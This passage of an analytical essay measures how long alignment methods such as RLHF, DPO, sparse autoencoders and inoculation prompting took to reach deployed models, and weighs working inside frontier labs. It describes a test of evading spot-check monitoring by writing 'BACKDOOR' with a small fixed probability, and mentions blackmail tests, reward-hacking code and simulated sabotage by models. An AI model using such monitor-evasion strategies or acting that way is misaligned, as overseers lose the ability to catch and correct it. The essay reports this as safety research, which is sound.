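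The companies also seem to have picked their best work. Papers that a company cited in its own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for its other papers. Those other companies had no reason to favour the laboratory, so they probably cited these papers more because they were more useful. Comparing research that a company used with research that it ignored would therefore credit the deployer for some of the effect of quality. The company's own patents may have drawn outsiders' attention to the papers, but that seems unlikely to account for a tenfold difference.

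Cause and effect are also hard to separate here. Premise 2 says that having a deployer leads to use. Arora and colleagues describe a link between use and how much research a company does afterwards. They estimate that about 0.64 of a citation from the company's own patents offsets the discouraging effect of one from a rival's patents. If managers expand the laboratories whose results they use and shrink the others, the laboratories that survive after some decades will be the ones with short lags, even if the deployer never made anything faster.

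The researchers do not claim to have shown causation. They used state tax credits for research to help isolate the effect of rivals, but they had nothing similar for a company's use of its own research. The estimate for a company's own use matters most for premise 2, and they warn that it may be too high, because a promising field would increase both how much research a company does and how much of it the company uses.

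### Successes paired with failures

None of these studies covered products that failed. Project SAPPHO, which began at the University of Sussex around 1970, looked at failures because its researchers had found almost no earlier work on them and a strong tendency to make myths out of successful innovations. Freeman (1971) reported on the first phase in *Diffusion of Technical Innovation*.

The team found pairs of companies that had tried to bring similar technology to the same market, where one succeeded and the other failed. They completed studies of 29 pairs in chemicals and scientific instruments. For each company, they usually interviewed three to six people, including the inventor, someone from marketing and often outsiders such as customers. They compared the companies in each pair on 201 measures.

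Only a few of these measures separated the successes from the failures. Neither the size of the company nor the size of its research department made a consistent difference. The clearest difference was that successful companies understood their users' needs much better. Some worked closely with customers, some did careful market research and some already had the necessary experience. Freeman concluded that this understanding was the hallmark of success, however the company had acquired it.

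This matters for premise 2 because almost all the companies, including the failures, did organised research of their own. They had researchers and a business under the same owner, and about half of them still failed. A company could also learn what users needed without owning them. The successful companies did more of the development in-house than the failures, but they also made better use of outside technology and advice.

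SAPPHO doesn't support the idea that understanding users made companies faster. Freeman wrote that the successful companies did their development work more efficiently, "but not necessarily more quickly", because they found the faults before the product went on sale. They also tended to put more people and money into development. So the companies that understood their users also made better products, and demand and quality are hard to separate, as with Pierce's vacuum tubes.

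The findings have some weaknesses. The team chose the pairs from the literature and from its own contacts, and most of the evidence came from people who already knew the outcomes. A manager whose product sold well will naturally say that the company understood its customers. And if none of the 201 measures mattered, about ten would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

### Twenty weapon systems

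The US military had carried out a much larger study a few years earlier, and it contains the nearest thing to a direct test of ownership. For the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969), teams of specialists identified what made 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile and a navigation satellite, better than their predecessors. They traced the improvements to 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it.

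The teams found that the military's own laboratories, industry and universities each produced a share of these events within a few percentage points of their share of research funds. Per dollar, then, the military's own laboratories were no better than the others at producing research that the military used. However, the universities that did best had groups such as MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which, unlike an ordinary department, combined science with engineering and some development.

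Who paid for the research seems to have mattered much more. Over most of the period, the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If money from every source had been equally productive for the military, the other funders would have supported nearly 40% of the research used in the weapons. But the department had supported 95% of it, directly or indirectly. That figure includes defence companies' own research, which they could afford because of earlier military contracts. So a sponsor that knew what it wanted got useful research from people it didn't employ.

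The study also found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years from the first idea to its use in developing a weapon, while some basic research with no such aim took 20 years or more. This is weaker evidence that demand shortens the lag than it first appears. People set specific problems when they think a solution is within reach, so the directed research may have been closer to use from the start. The teams also traced events back only to 1945, so a discovery with a lag of 40 years could not have appeared.

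In over 85% of the technological events, somebody working on an application had defined the problem before the work began. But the teams started from existing weapons and worked backwards, so they never counted the research that failed. If 85% of the failures also began with a problem defined this way, then defining it made no difference to whether the research succeeded.

Hindsight may be most useful for its description of how research got from one group to another. The teams thought that the best predictors of use were whether the scientist knew which engineers needed the work, and whether those engineers knew which scientist was doing it. Most transfer happened through personal contact. The research behind the transistor, inertial guidance and rocket engines was largely independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew design engineers' problems in detail.

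Being close to the customer's established experts was not always an advantage. In several important cases, the scientist's peers disagreed about the merit of the approach that eventually succeeded, and the scientist had to leave the group and find money elsewhere, much as Gary Starkweather did at Xerox. The report recommended keeping several sources of funding for every field.

### Ownership, demand, attention and people

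In-house deployers might shorten the lag for at least four reasons, all of which were present at Bell Labs. Common ownership might itself shorten it. Or the lag might be short because somebody wants the result, because the people who could use the result notice it, or because someone who understands it comes to work on the product.

Ownership has the least support. The military's own laboratories did no better per dollar than its contractors, and most of SAPPHO's failures had research and business in the same organisation. No study here compares the lag of equally good results with and without an in-house deployer, so ownership might still save time. It could at least remove the licence negotiations that held up the physicists' amplifier. But premise 2, read as a claim about who owns the laboratory, is unproven, and the evidence is slightly against it.

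Demand explains short lags much better. It appears in cases from chemicals, scientific instruments and weapons, which suggests that its effect isn't limited to telephone monopolies, though nearly all the cases are hardware. But demand and research quality are hard to separate as explanations, because demand probably works partly by improving the research and partly by making someone ready to receive it.

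The evidence for attention is more rigorous but more limited. Bikard compared nearly identical discoveries and showed that inventors can neglect one because of where it came from, but the study covered few discoveries and measured neglect only through citations. The evidence for people comes from many more companies and a better method for establishing cause. Neither set of evidence measures lag directly.

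We can still say that results are more likely to be used, and perhaps sooner, when somebody wants them, trusts them and has people who understand them. An in-house deployer is one way to meet these conditions, and a sponsor with a clear need, a start-up or a newly hired PhD can meet some of them. Premise 3 holds up only if we replace ownership with these conditions, and even then the step from more use to faster use is mostly a guess.

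Better data could separate the four explanations.

| Possible cause | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Finished but unused results at laboratories whose owners sold them for unrelated reasons, against similar results at laboratories that stayed put |
| Demand | Results that meet a need the deployer wrote down before the research began, against equally good results that meet no such need |
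| Attention | Outside results that engineers hear about because someone picked them at random, against the ones that nobody mentioned to them |
| People | How soon a company uses a paper after hiring one of its authors, against how soon similar companies use the same paper without hiring any |

All of these comparisons need the dates when each result first worked and was first used, a rating of its quality made before anyone knew what would become of it, and a record of the results that nobody used. The most informative addition would be to repeat Bikard's study with the in-house patents put back and with dates of first use instead of citations. If companies used their own discoveries years before outsiders used the twin discoveries from universities, that would be the first good evidence for the claim in its original form.

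## How long alignment methods took to reach deployed models

Most of the evidence so far concerns hardware, so the time alignment methods took to reach deployed models tests premise 2 more directly. The dates are also fairly easy to find. Researchers usually post a paper as soon as they finish it, and developers release most new models with a system card, a report on how they tested the model and, in part, how they trained it.

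The lag here is the time from an alignment method's first public description to its first use. A method counts as used once a developer has trained or safety-tested a model with it and let other people use that model. Experiments on models that never leave the laboratory don't count.

### Learning from human preferences

A newly trained language model only continues text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of asking the company's GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might instead explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a random web page.

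Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) corrects this in stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. People then pick the better answer from each of a set of pairs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices so that it can score any answer. Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that score well, while keeping it close to the fine-tuned version, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

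Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described the core of this method in June 2017, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They tried it on video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI researchers had a version for language models by 2019. OpenAI deployed an early version of its InstructGPT models in January 2021, according to its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* reports that selected customers tried them that year. In January 2022 OpenAI made them the default for all customers, and said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. Its paper on the models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, followed on 4 March.

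The method therefore took about three and a half years to reach a limited release and four and a half to reach the default models. Both figures may be too low. In October 2022 OpenAI published a list of its models and how it had trained each one. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post, reports that text-davinci-002, one of the instruction-following models on sale that year, was trained on human-written examples and on sample answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. That process uses human judgement but no reward model or reinforcement learning. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that the next model, text-davinci-003, used both. That model came out in November 2022, almost five and a half years after the first paper.

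This case is awkward for the claim about in-house deployers because the researchers and the company that used their work were largely the same organisation. A defender of the claim could reply that OpenAI had nothing to deploy for half of this time. It first sold access to a language model in June 2020, when it opened its API, a service that lets customers' software send text to the model. Counting from then, the early InstructGPT took seven months to deploy, the default models 19 and text-davinci-003 29.

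The later starting date does shorten the lag, but it also reduces the part that ownership can explain. From 2017 to 2020 OpenAI employed the researchers and owned their results, yet the method was not deployed. OpenAI deployed it once paying customers wanted a model that would do what they asked, which looks more like an effect of demand than of ownership. The later date also leaves out some technical progress, because the language models of 2017 were too weak for anyone to want them as assistants.

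### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Constitutional AI reached a deployed model much faster, in three months. Yuntao Bai and colleagues described it in December 2022. A model criticises its own answers using a written list of principles and rewrites them, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. A model then does part of the human judges' work by comparing pairs of answers according to the principles. The rest of the training proceeds as in RLHF. Anthropic released Claude, which it had trained this way, in March 2023.

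Anthropic was already building Claude while its researchers wrote the paper, so the three months between the two announcements don't measure how long the company took to use the method once it worked. The method was also easy for Anthropic to adopt, because the company already had everything it needed for RLHF and the new step mostly replaced people with a model. Anthropic has kept the method in some form. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the techniques it used.

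### Direct preference optimization

The best-documented method from outside the labs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which six researchers at Stanford University published on 29 May 2023. They wanted the benefits of RLHF without the reward model or the reinforcement learning, which they considered complex and often unstable (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023).

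RLHF looks for the model π that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for straying from the starting model π_ref. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. Earlier work had already found the ideal solution, which is to multiply the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this equation to give the reward in terms of the model:

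r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z(x) is very expensive to estimate, which had made the equation hard to use. But the standard formula for human choices, the Bradley-Terry model, depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer w to answer l is then

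σ( β log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training consists of adjusting the model so that this formula gives a high probability to the choices people really made.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has so far doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The expression inside the brackets is then 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½), or about 0.14, and the predicted chance is about 53%, up from 50% at the start of training. Training still pushes the model strongly to widen the gap, but less so as its predictions come to match people's choices.

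A developer who already has human comparisons can use DPO with an ordinary training run. The Stanford team found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and holding short dialogues, though they tested it only on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Other people then needed a few months to make DPO work well. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on these methods that finding the right data and settings took until about the autumn of 2023. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, had to be surprisingly low. An open model called Zephyr-β made DPO popular in October. On 11 December the French company Mistral AI opened its first commercial API. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) names DPO among the techniques used to train the models on the API, and its *Mixtral of experts* (2023) confirms that one of them, Mixtral 8x7B,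 had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. DPO reached a commercial API just over six months after it was published.

Meta took longer, releasing models trained with DPO in July 2024, 14 months after the Stanford paper. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that the team used DPO because more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale, which is close to the Stanford researchers' own argument for it. Neither Meta nor Mistral had employed those researchers to do the work, and both companies could have used RLHF, which OpenAI had already shown to work.

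DPO also had a rival from a large developer. Researchers at Google published sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC-HF, slightly earlier in May 2023. It also learns directly from comparisons, by training a model to give the better answer a higher probability by some margin. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert says SLiC-HF came first and attributes its failure to catch on to "a combination of luck and effectiveness". There is no public record of a deployed model that used it. Google may have used it without saying so, but other developers adopted DPO, the university's method.

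### Outside rules and tests

Other outside contributions concern how developers decide whether a model is safe to release. Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer checks its models for dangerous abilities and commits to stronger safeguards once a model passes a given threshold. The group that is now METR, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), published a proposal for such policies in September 2023. Anthropic published its own policy the same month. A company could hardly write one in a few weeks, so Anthropic must have known of the idea before the proposal came out.

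A policy has no effect until the developer applies it to a model. Anthropic reported evaluations under its policy when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, so six months is a fairer figure for the lag. Applying the policy then became a routine part of Anthropic's releases. For Claude Opus 4.5, one team at Anthropic wrote a report on the model's dangerous abilities, another team criticised the report, and the chief executive and a designated officer decided which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, still describes the tests the policy requires before any others.

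But Anthropic also controls what the policy says. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises a change to the policy's threshold for new biological and chemical threats. The threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people planning an attack. It now covers only models that can substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, which is a higher bar. Anthropic described the change as a clarification in its system card, but Mowshowitz calls it a weakening. A company can therefore adopt an outside group's idea quickly and still turn it into something the group would not have proposed.

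The lag is hard to measure in the same way for testing by outsiders. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 described tests by ARC for signs that the model could act and spread on its own. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access, so the first description of such tests and their first use almost have to coincide. The lag of zero reflects OpenAI's decision to give ARC access, and is weak evidence of how quickly developers adopt outside work in general. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.5 itself, but it also reported tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and a few other third parties.

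A test that outsiders design and the developer runs is easier to date. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research and his colleagues published Subversion Strategy in December 2024. They wanted to know whether a model could misbehave so rarely that spot checks would miss it. In Anthropic's version, the model has to write "BACKDOOR" at least once over many separate runs, but never in the 10% of runs that somebody checks. It can't remember its other runs or tell which ones are checked.

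The best strategy is to write the word with the same small probability in every run. If q is the chance that the word never appears in the checked runs, the chance of success is q(1 − q⁹), which is at most about 70%. Claude Opus 4.5 failed with more than a trivially small number of runs unless Anthropic let it reason in private first. With private reasoning, it succeeded 63% of the time with 1,000 runs, close to the limit. The card came out in November 2025, so the test took at most 11 months to reach a deployed model's safety assessment, and less if Anthropic had used it on an earlier model.

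### Sparse autoencoders

Alignment research has at least two close parallels to Bikard's twin discoveries, in which a company and a university found the same thing at about the same time. One is the use of sparse autoencoders to see what is going on inside a language model.

A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands or more. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can recognise, such as deception or a particular place. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, who worked outside the frontier labs at groups such as EleutherAI and Apollo Research, showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. A team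 at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which had much the same idea, in October.

The outside team noted that the method needs no labelled data and uses orders of magnitude less computing power than training the model. They hoped it might eventually help produce a complete list of a model's features, which could guarantee that the model would not deceive people. Researchers still cite both papers, for example in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026).

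In May 2024 Anthropic used its version to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that customers were already using. This research played no part in the decision to release the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) was the company's first to include a safety assessment that used tools of this kind. It came 23 months after Anthropic's own paper and 24 months after the outside one.

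The card for Claude Opus 4.5, published two months later, shows why it may have taken so long. Anthropic looked for the features that had grown most active during the later stages of training. In tests that tempted the model to commit blackmail, one of these features represented storytelling. This could mean the model increasingly took the tests for fiction, but Anthropic said the significance was unclear. A developer can compute features fairly easily and still not know what to do about them. Around the same time, according to Transformer, Google DeepMind said it was pulling back from some of its work on understanding models' internals. Google DeepMind also had in-house researchers, and evidently judged the work less useful.

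Anthropic built on its own paper rather than its outside twin. But Hoagy Cunningham, who co-wrote the outside paper, had joined Anthropic by May 2024 and is a co-author of the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. His move partly merged the two lines of work more than a year before either affected a safety assessment.

### Inoculation prompting

The other twin papers, on inoculation prompting, appeared in October 2025. Developers often train a model on examples that teach a useful skill together with a bad habit. A model might learn to program from solutions written to pass the one visible test that fail on every other input. With inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to show the bad habit to the training examples, and leave it out when people use the model. The model then tends to associate the habit with the instruction.

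*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) came mostly from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, with contributors at universities and the UK AI Security Institute. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were always in Spanish and always in capitals. When they added the line "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals. They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the problem in three settings. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising to the model, so training on them changes its overall behaviour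 less.

The other team came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme, Redwood Research and elsewhere. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating in code, flattery, toxic comments and a false pattern in restaurant reviews. They trained a small model entirely on cheating solutions, and with two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct programs than before the training. The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. When they taught a model to agree with users' sums, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

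Anthropic had started using inoculation prompting before either paper existed. It reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it has used the method in many of its coding exercises since training Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. By the usual measure, the lag was minus five months. Wichers and colleagues had tested the method only on fixed examples and left reinforcement learning to future work. Anthropic was already using it in reinforcement learning, so someone who knew only the paper would have thought the method was much further from use than it was.

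The card cites both papers, and Anthropic's post on the research says that Tan and colleagues studied the method at the same time and proposed its name. The inside version therefore got no visible advantage in credit. It could not have had an advantage in speed either, because Anthropic used the method before both papers, so neither can have led to that use. A fair comparison would need a different developer that adopted the method after October 2025 and said where it had learned of it, and there is no public record of one.

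Outsiders have since found faults in the method. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculating instruction. Some harmless-looking instructions still led these models to give misaligned answers, but had no such effect on the original model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes the risk that restoring the training phrase, or a close paraphrase, brings the bad behaviour back. It also tests a further round of training that teaches the model to answer normally even when the phrase is present.

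These experiments used deliberately harmful training data, whereas Anthropic's instructions only tell the model that a shortcut is acceptable in a particular exercise, so Anthropic's models may not have the same faults. But Anthropic was using the method in deployed models nearly a year before *Conditional misalignment* appeared. When the lag is negative, a method goes into use before anyone outside the company can examine it.

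### Newer methods

A few methods are too new to have a meaningful lag. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), for example, moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training. After the researchers fine-tuned models on risky advice, one of the inoculated models gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions on that subject, compared with 49% for a model without the treatment. On other subjects the rates were 17% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the subject of the fine-tuning and about equally well on other subjects, so developers have no strong reason to switch to the new method, and none has reported using it.

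In a 2026 post, Anthropic describes changes to its alignment training since Claude 4. For the Claude 4 models, nearly all the exercises in refusing harmful requests were plain conversations. Anthropic then added descriptions of tools the model could use, though they didn't help with the request, and varied the instructions. This substantially reduced the model's misbehaviour in tests where it acted on its own. Anthropic doesn't say when it first deployed a model trained this way. It presents these as lessons about its production training, so the method probably reached deployed models around the time of the post or earlier.

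### The lags side by side

| Method | Origin | First public description | First documented use | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind | June 2017 | Early InstructGPT, January 2021; full method, November 2022 | 43 or 65 |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 3 |
| SLiC-HF | Google | May 2023 | None on record | None |
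| Sparse autoencoders (inside paper) | Anthropic | October 2023 | Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 23 |
| Inoculation prompting (inside paper) | Anthropic, Redwood Research and others | October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, May 2025 | −5 |
| Refusal training with tools | Anthropic | 2026 | After Claude 4, no exact date | Unknown |
| Tests by outsiders before release | ARC | March 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 0 |
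| Direct preference optimization | Stanford | May 2023 | Mistral's API, December 2023 | 6 |
| Responsible scaling policy | ARC's evaluation group, now METR | September 2023 | Claude 3, March 2024 | 6 |
| Sparse autoencoders (outside paper) | EleutherAI, Apollo Research and others | September 2023 | Same as the inside paper | 24 |
| Subversion Strategy test | Redwood Research and others | December 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 11 at most |
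| Inoculation prompting (outside paper) | Center on Long-Term Risk and others | October 2025 | Same as the inside paper | −5 |

The four in-house methods with usable dates took a median of 13 months to reach deployed models, and the six outside ones took a median of about six months. The outside median is still about six months if we exclude the outside papers on sparse autoencoders and inoculation prompting, which Anthropic may not have relied on.

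Counting OpenAI's lag from June 2020 makes the in-house methods look faster, but the same allowance should then apply to every other developer. The lag for Constitutional AI becomes zero, because Anthropic had no public product before March 2023. The lag for DPO at Mistral also becomes zero, because Mistral began serving models trained with it on the day it opened its first commercial service. With the outside twins left out again, the median lag is three and a half months for in-house methods and three months for outside methods. If text-davinci-003 is counted as the first use of RLHF, the in-house median is eleven and a half months.

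With so few cases, we can't conclude that outside work is faster, or even equally fast. The outside list also includes a policy and two kinds of test, which a developer can adopt without changing how it trains anything. Among training methods whose origin is clear, we can only compare RLHF and Constitutional AI with DPO, which took longer than one and much less time than the other. Still, if having an in-house deployer usually saved years, we would expect some sign of it in these cases, and there is none.

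### Missing cases

The table, like the Potomac Institute's first list of DARPA products, consists almost entirely of successes. Independent groups publish many alignment papers that no developer ever uses. Labs presumably abandon many ideas too, but mostly without publishing a paper about them. An in-house researcher could have a much better chance of seeing a result used, even if the results that are used take equally long to reach deployed models whether they come from labs or independent groups.

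Secrecy also makes the dates less certain. For about ten months in 2022, many careful readers believed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with full RLHF. In the forum discussion *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, people disagree about whether the company misled them or did little to correct the mistake, but at least one admits making it. Transformer reports that labs have restricted what their staff may publish since about 2022. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for anything unflattering. Anthropic says only that it trained Claude Opus 4.5 with "a variety of techniques", of which it names two, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever adopted DPO or how soon after the Stanford paper.

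This secrecy probably makes both groups' lags look longer than they were, because a developer may use a method for some time before mentioning it. But it can also make an in-house lag look shorter, because a lab can wait to publish until the method is already in a product. If we could measure from the day each method first worked in the laboratory, the lag for inoculation prompting would be positive and Constitutional AI's would be longer than three months. An outside group normally has to publish before a developer can learn of its work, so its lag is measured from an earlier stage.

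The labels "inside" and "outside" are also less clear than the table implies. Christiano was at OpenAI when he wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, and later founded ARC, where METR began. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Mallen, who worked at Redwood Research, co-wrote both the outside test and the inside paper on inoculation prompting. DPO has the clearest outside origin and is the only method here that spread to several developers with no sign of a personal connection.

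### Ease of adoption

The amount of work a method requires of its user seems to explain these lags better than where the method came from. A developer can try inoculation prompting by adding a sentence or two to the training prompts. DPO requires a set of comparisons and a new formula in the training code. The first company to use RLHF on a product had to recruit people to judge answers, build a reward model and get an unstable algorithm to work reliably. Sparse autoencoders take little compute to train, but someone must then interpret thousands of features and decide whether any of them should delay a release. The methods that took the least work came into use within about six months, and those that took the most needed two years or longer.

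Constitutional AI has at least as many steps as RLHF, but Anthropic already had most of them in place. Similarly, Xerox found a laser printer easier to make than a computer because it already made copiers. How hard a method is to adopt depends on how much the particular developer has to add to what it already has. In-house researchers may be good at judging that because they know the existing training system.

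SLiC-HF is a better counterexample. It was also much simpler than RLHF, and it came out before DPO. So ease alone can't be enough for a method to be adopted, and Lambert may be right that luck played a part.

Usefulness also affects whether developers adopt a method. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Gleave, the head of the nonprofit FAR.AI, points out in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) that no law requires developers to use RLHF, but a company that didn't would be at a disadvantage. He urges researchers to develop safety techniques that developers would also want in order to stay competitive. Usefulness helps explain why RLHF eventually reached nearly every developer, but not why OpenAI, the first, took so long, because OpenAI stood to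 benefit just as much as those that followed.

DPO may look easy partly because several companies have now used it, but the Stanford team had already called it simple to implement in the DPO paper, months before Mistral used it. The team had an interest in making RLHF sound difficult, although Meta, which had no stake in the paper, came to a similar view.

Ease can't fully explain inoculation prompting's head start, however. The idea was just as easy for Tan and colleagues to try, and they did, but they weren't in a position to train Claude. They could test their instruction on experimental models and publish the results, whereas Anthropic could apply it in training a model that customers would use a few months later, without first persuading anyone outside the company.

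## Whether faster use favours doing alignment work inside frontier labs

Anthropic's head start with inoculation prompting suggests premise 4 is at least partly true. A frontier lab is an in-house deployer for its alignment researchers, with a live product and engineers who can change it.

A lab's product and training teams can release the next model without a colleague's safety method, whereas AT&T's operating companies had to buy their equipment from Western Electric. The teams may decide that the method uses too much computing power or makes the model worse at something customers pay for. Anyone who joins a lab to be near the teams that deploy its models needs to know what those teams are likely to accept.

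### What a lab asks for

A lab mostly wants methods that fix the model it is about to release. Inoculation prompting and Anthropic's refusal training with tools both dealt with faults that models had already shown. A company that releases a new model every few months keeps finding such faults and has good reason to fund work on fixing them.

The founders of Sequent think this is not enough. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the alignment theory start-up Timaeus set up the nonprofit in 2026. They call the labs' approach "essentially reactive", as quoted by Clark in *Import AI 461*. They accept that the labs' methods work, but object that nobody can tell in advance when they will fail. They want sound reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in training and tests will also behave well on long tasks in the real world. They doubt that the labs' experiments will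 provide these reasons before somebody trains a superintelligence.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, partly defends the labs. He thinks surprising failures are more or less fine in today's systems, because companies have learned to watch for them and work on them. But he expects to need better techniques once AI systems do more of the research on their successors, and he welcomes Sequent for that reason. He and Sequent seem to agree about what the labs do well. Bell's systems engineers also worked reactively, starting from whatever was wearing out, and this served the telephone system well. This approach is riskier if the next model may fail in a way that no earlier model has.

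Labs have less reason to ask for theory. A proof about how training generalises could take years and might not apply to any real model. Bell could pay for such work out of a monopoly's income, but frontier labs compete with one another. TechBriefly (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI refused or cut resource requests from researchers whose projects did not involve large language models. *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Jerry Tworek, who led the development of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, left to do research he called "hard to do at OpenAI". Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, replied that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research. This is only indirect evidence, because none of it concerns alignment work, but alignment theory is at least as far from the product as those projects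 were.

A lab's support for a safety team can also end quickly. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The technology news site TNW reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team's successor, the Mission Alignment team, lasted 16 months. OpenAI has since merged safety with research, which it says is meant to give safety a more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

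That merger could help a method reach a product sooner, as Bell's branch laboratories did for the transistor, but it leaves fewer people whose only job is to object. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team.

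Research that might delay a release meets even more resistance, because a delay loses the lab sales and perhaps its lead. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers influenced which projects people took on, since few wanted to spend months on something they couldn't publish. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks.

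Labs do publish unwelcome findings about themselves. In a risk report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged the overall risk very low, but said this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. Staff at Anthropic also worked with researchers at AISI and elsewhere on a study in which frontier models sabotaged code and helped users commit fraud in simulations. These publications are good evidence that a lab can tolerate bad news, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a product because of it. Outsiders rarely hear about the occasions when a lab had to decide whether to do so.

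### Two years or ten

According to premise 5, speed of use should weigh heavily in deciding where to work. How heavily depends on the deadline. Suppose that every result comes into use eventually, and that half of those still waiting do so every m years, where m is the median lag. The chance that a result is in use within T years is then

1 − 2^(−T/m)

Suppose the median time before alignment work is used is one year if it is done inside a lab and three years if it is done outside. These illustrative figures favour the labs, since the alignment methods with known dates showed no advantage for in-house work. Suppose also that the outside project is worth 1.5 times as much, because nobody else would do it, while the lab could have hired someone nearly as good.

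| Years after the result | Chance of use, inside | Chance of use, outside | Outside chance × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 4.35 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 1.35 |

The inside project is better at two years, the two are level at about four years and four months, and the outside project is better at ten years. The advantage of speed shrinks because, given enough time, the slower project gets used too. If x = 2^(−T/3), the inside project's chance of being used is 1 − x³ and the outside project's is 1 − x, so the inside chance is 1 + x + x² times the outside chance. That multiple is nearly 3 over very short periods, 2.03 at two years and 1.11 at ten. The outside project is the better choice only if its value, divided by the inside project's, is greater than that multiple.

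In this version, a method that comes into use on the last day counts as much as one that has been in use for years. If we count years in use instead, early adoption matters more, and the two projects are level at about eight years, with the outside one still ahead at ten.

People may therefore disagree about where to work because they disagree about when AI will become dangerous. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects a take-off within two years may feel there's no time to stand around writing papers. For that person, the first row of the table matters most. Someone who expects the hardest problems to arrive in the late 2030s should care much less about a lag of a year or two.

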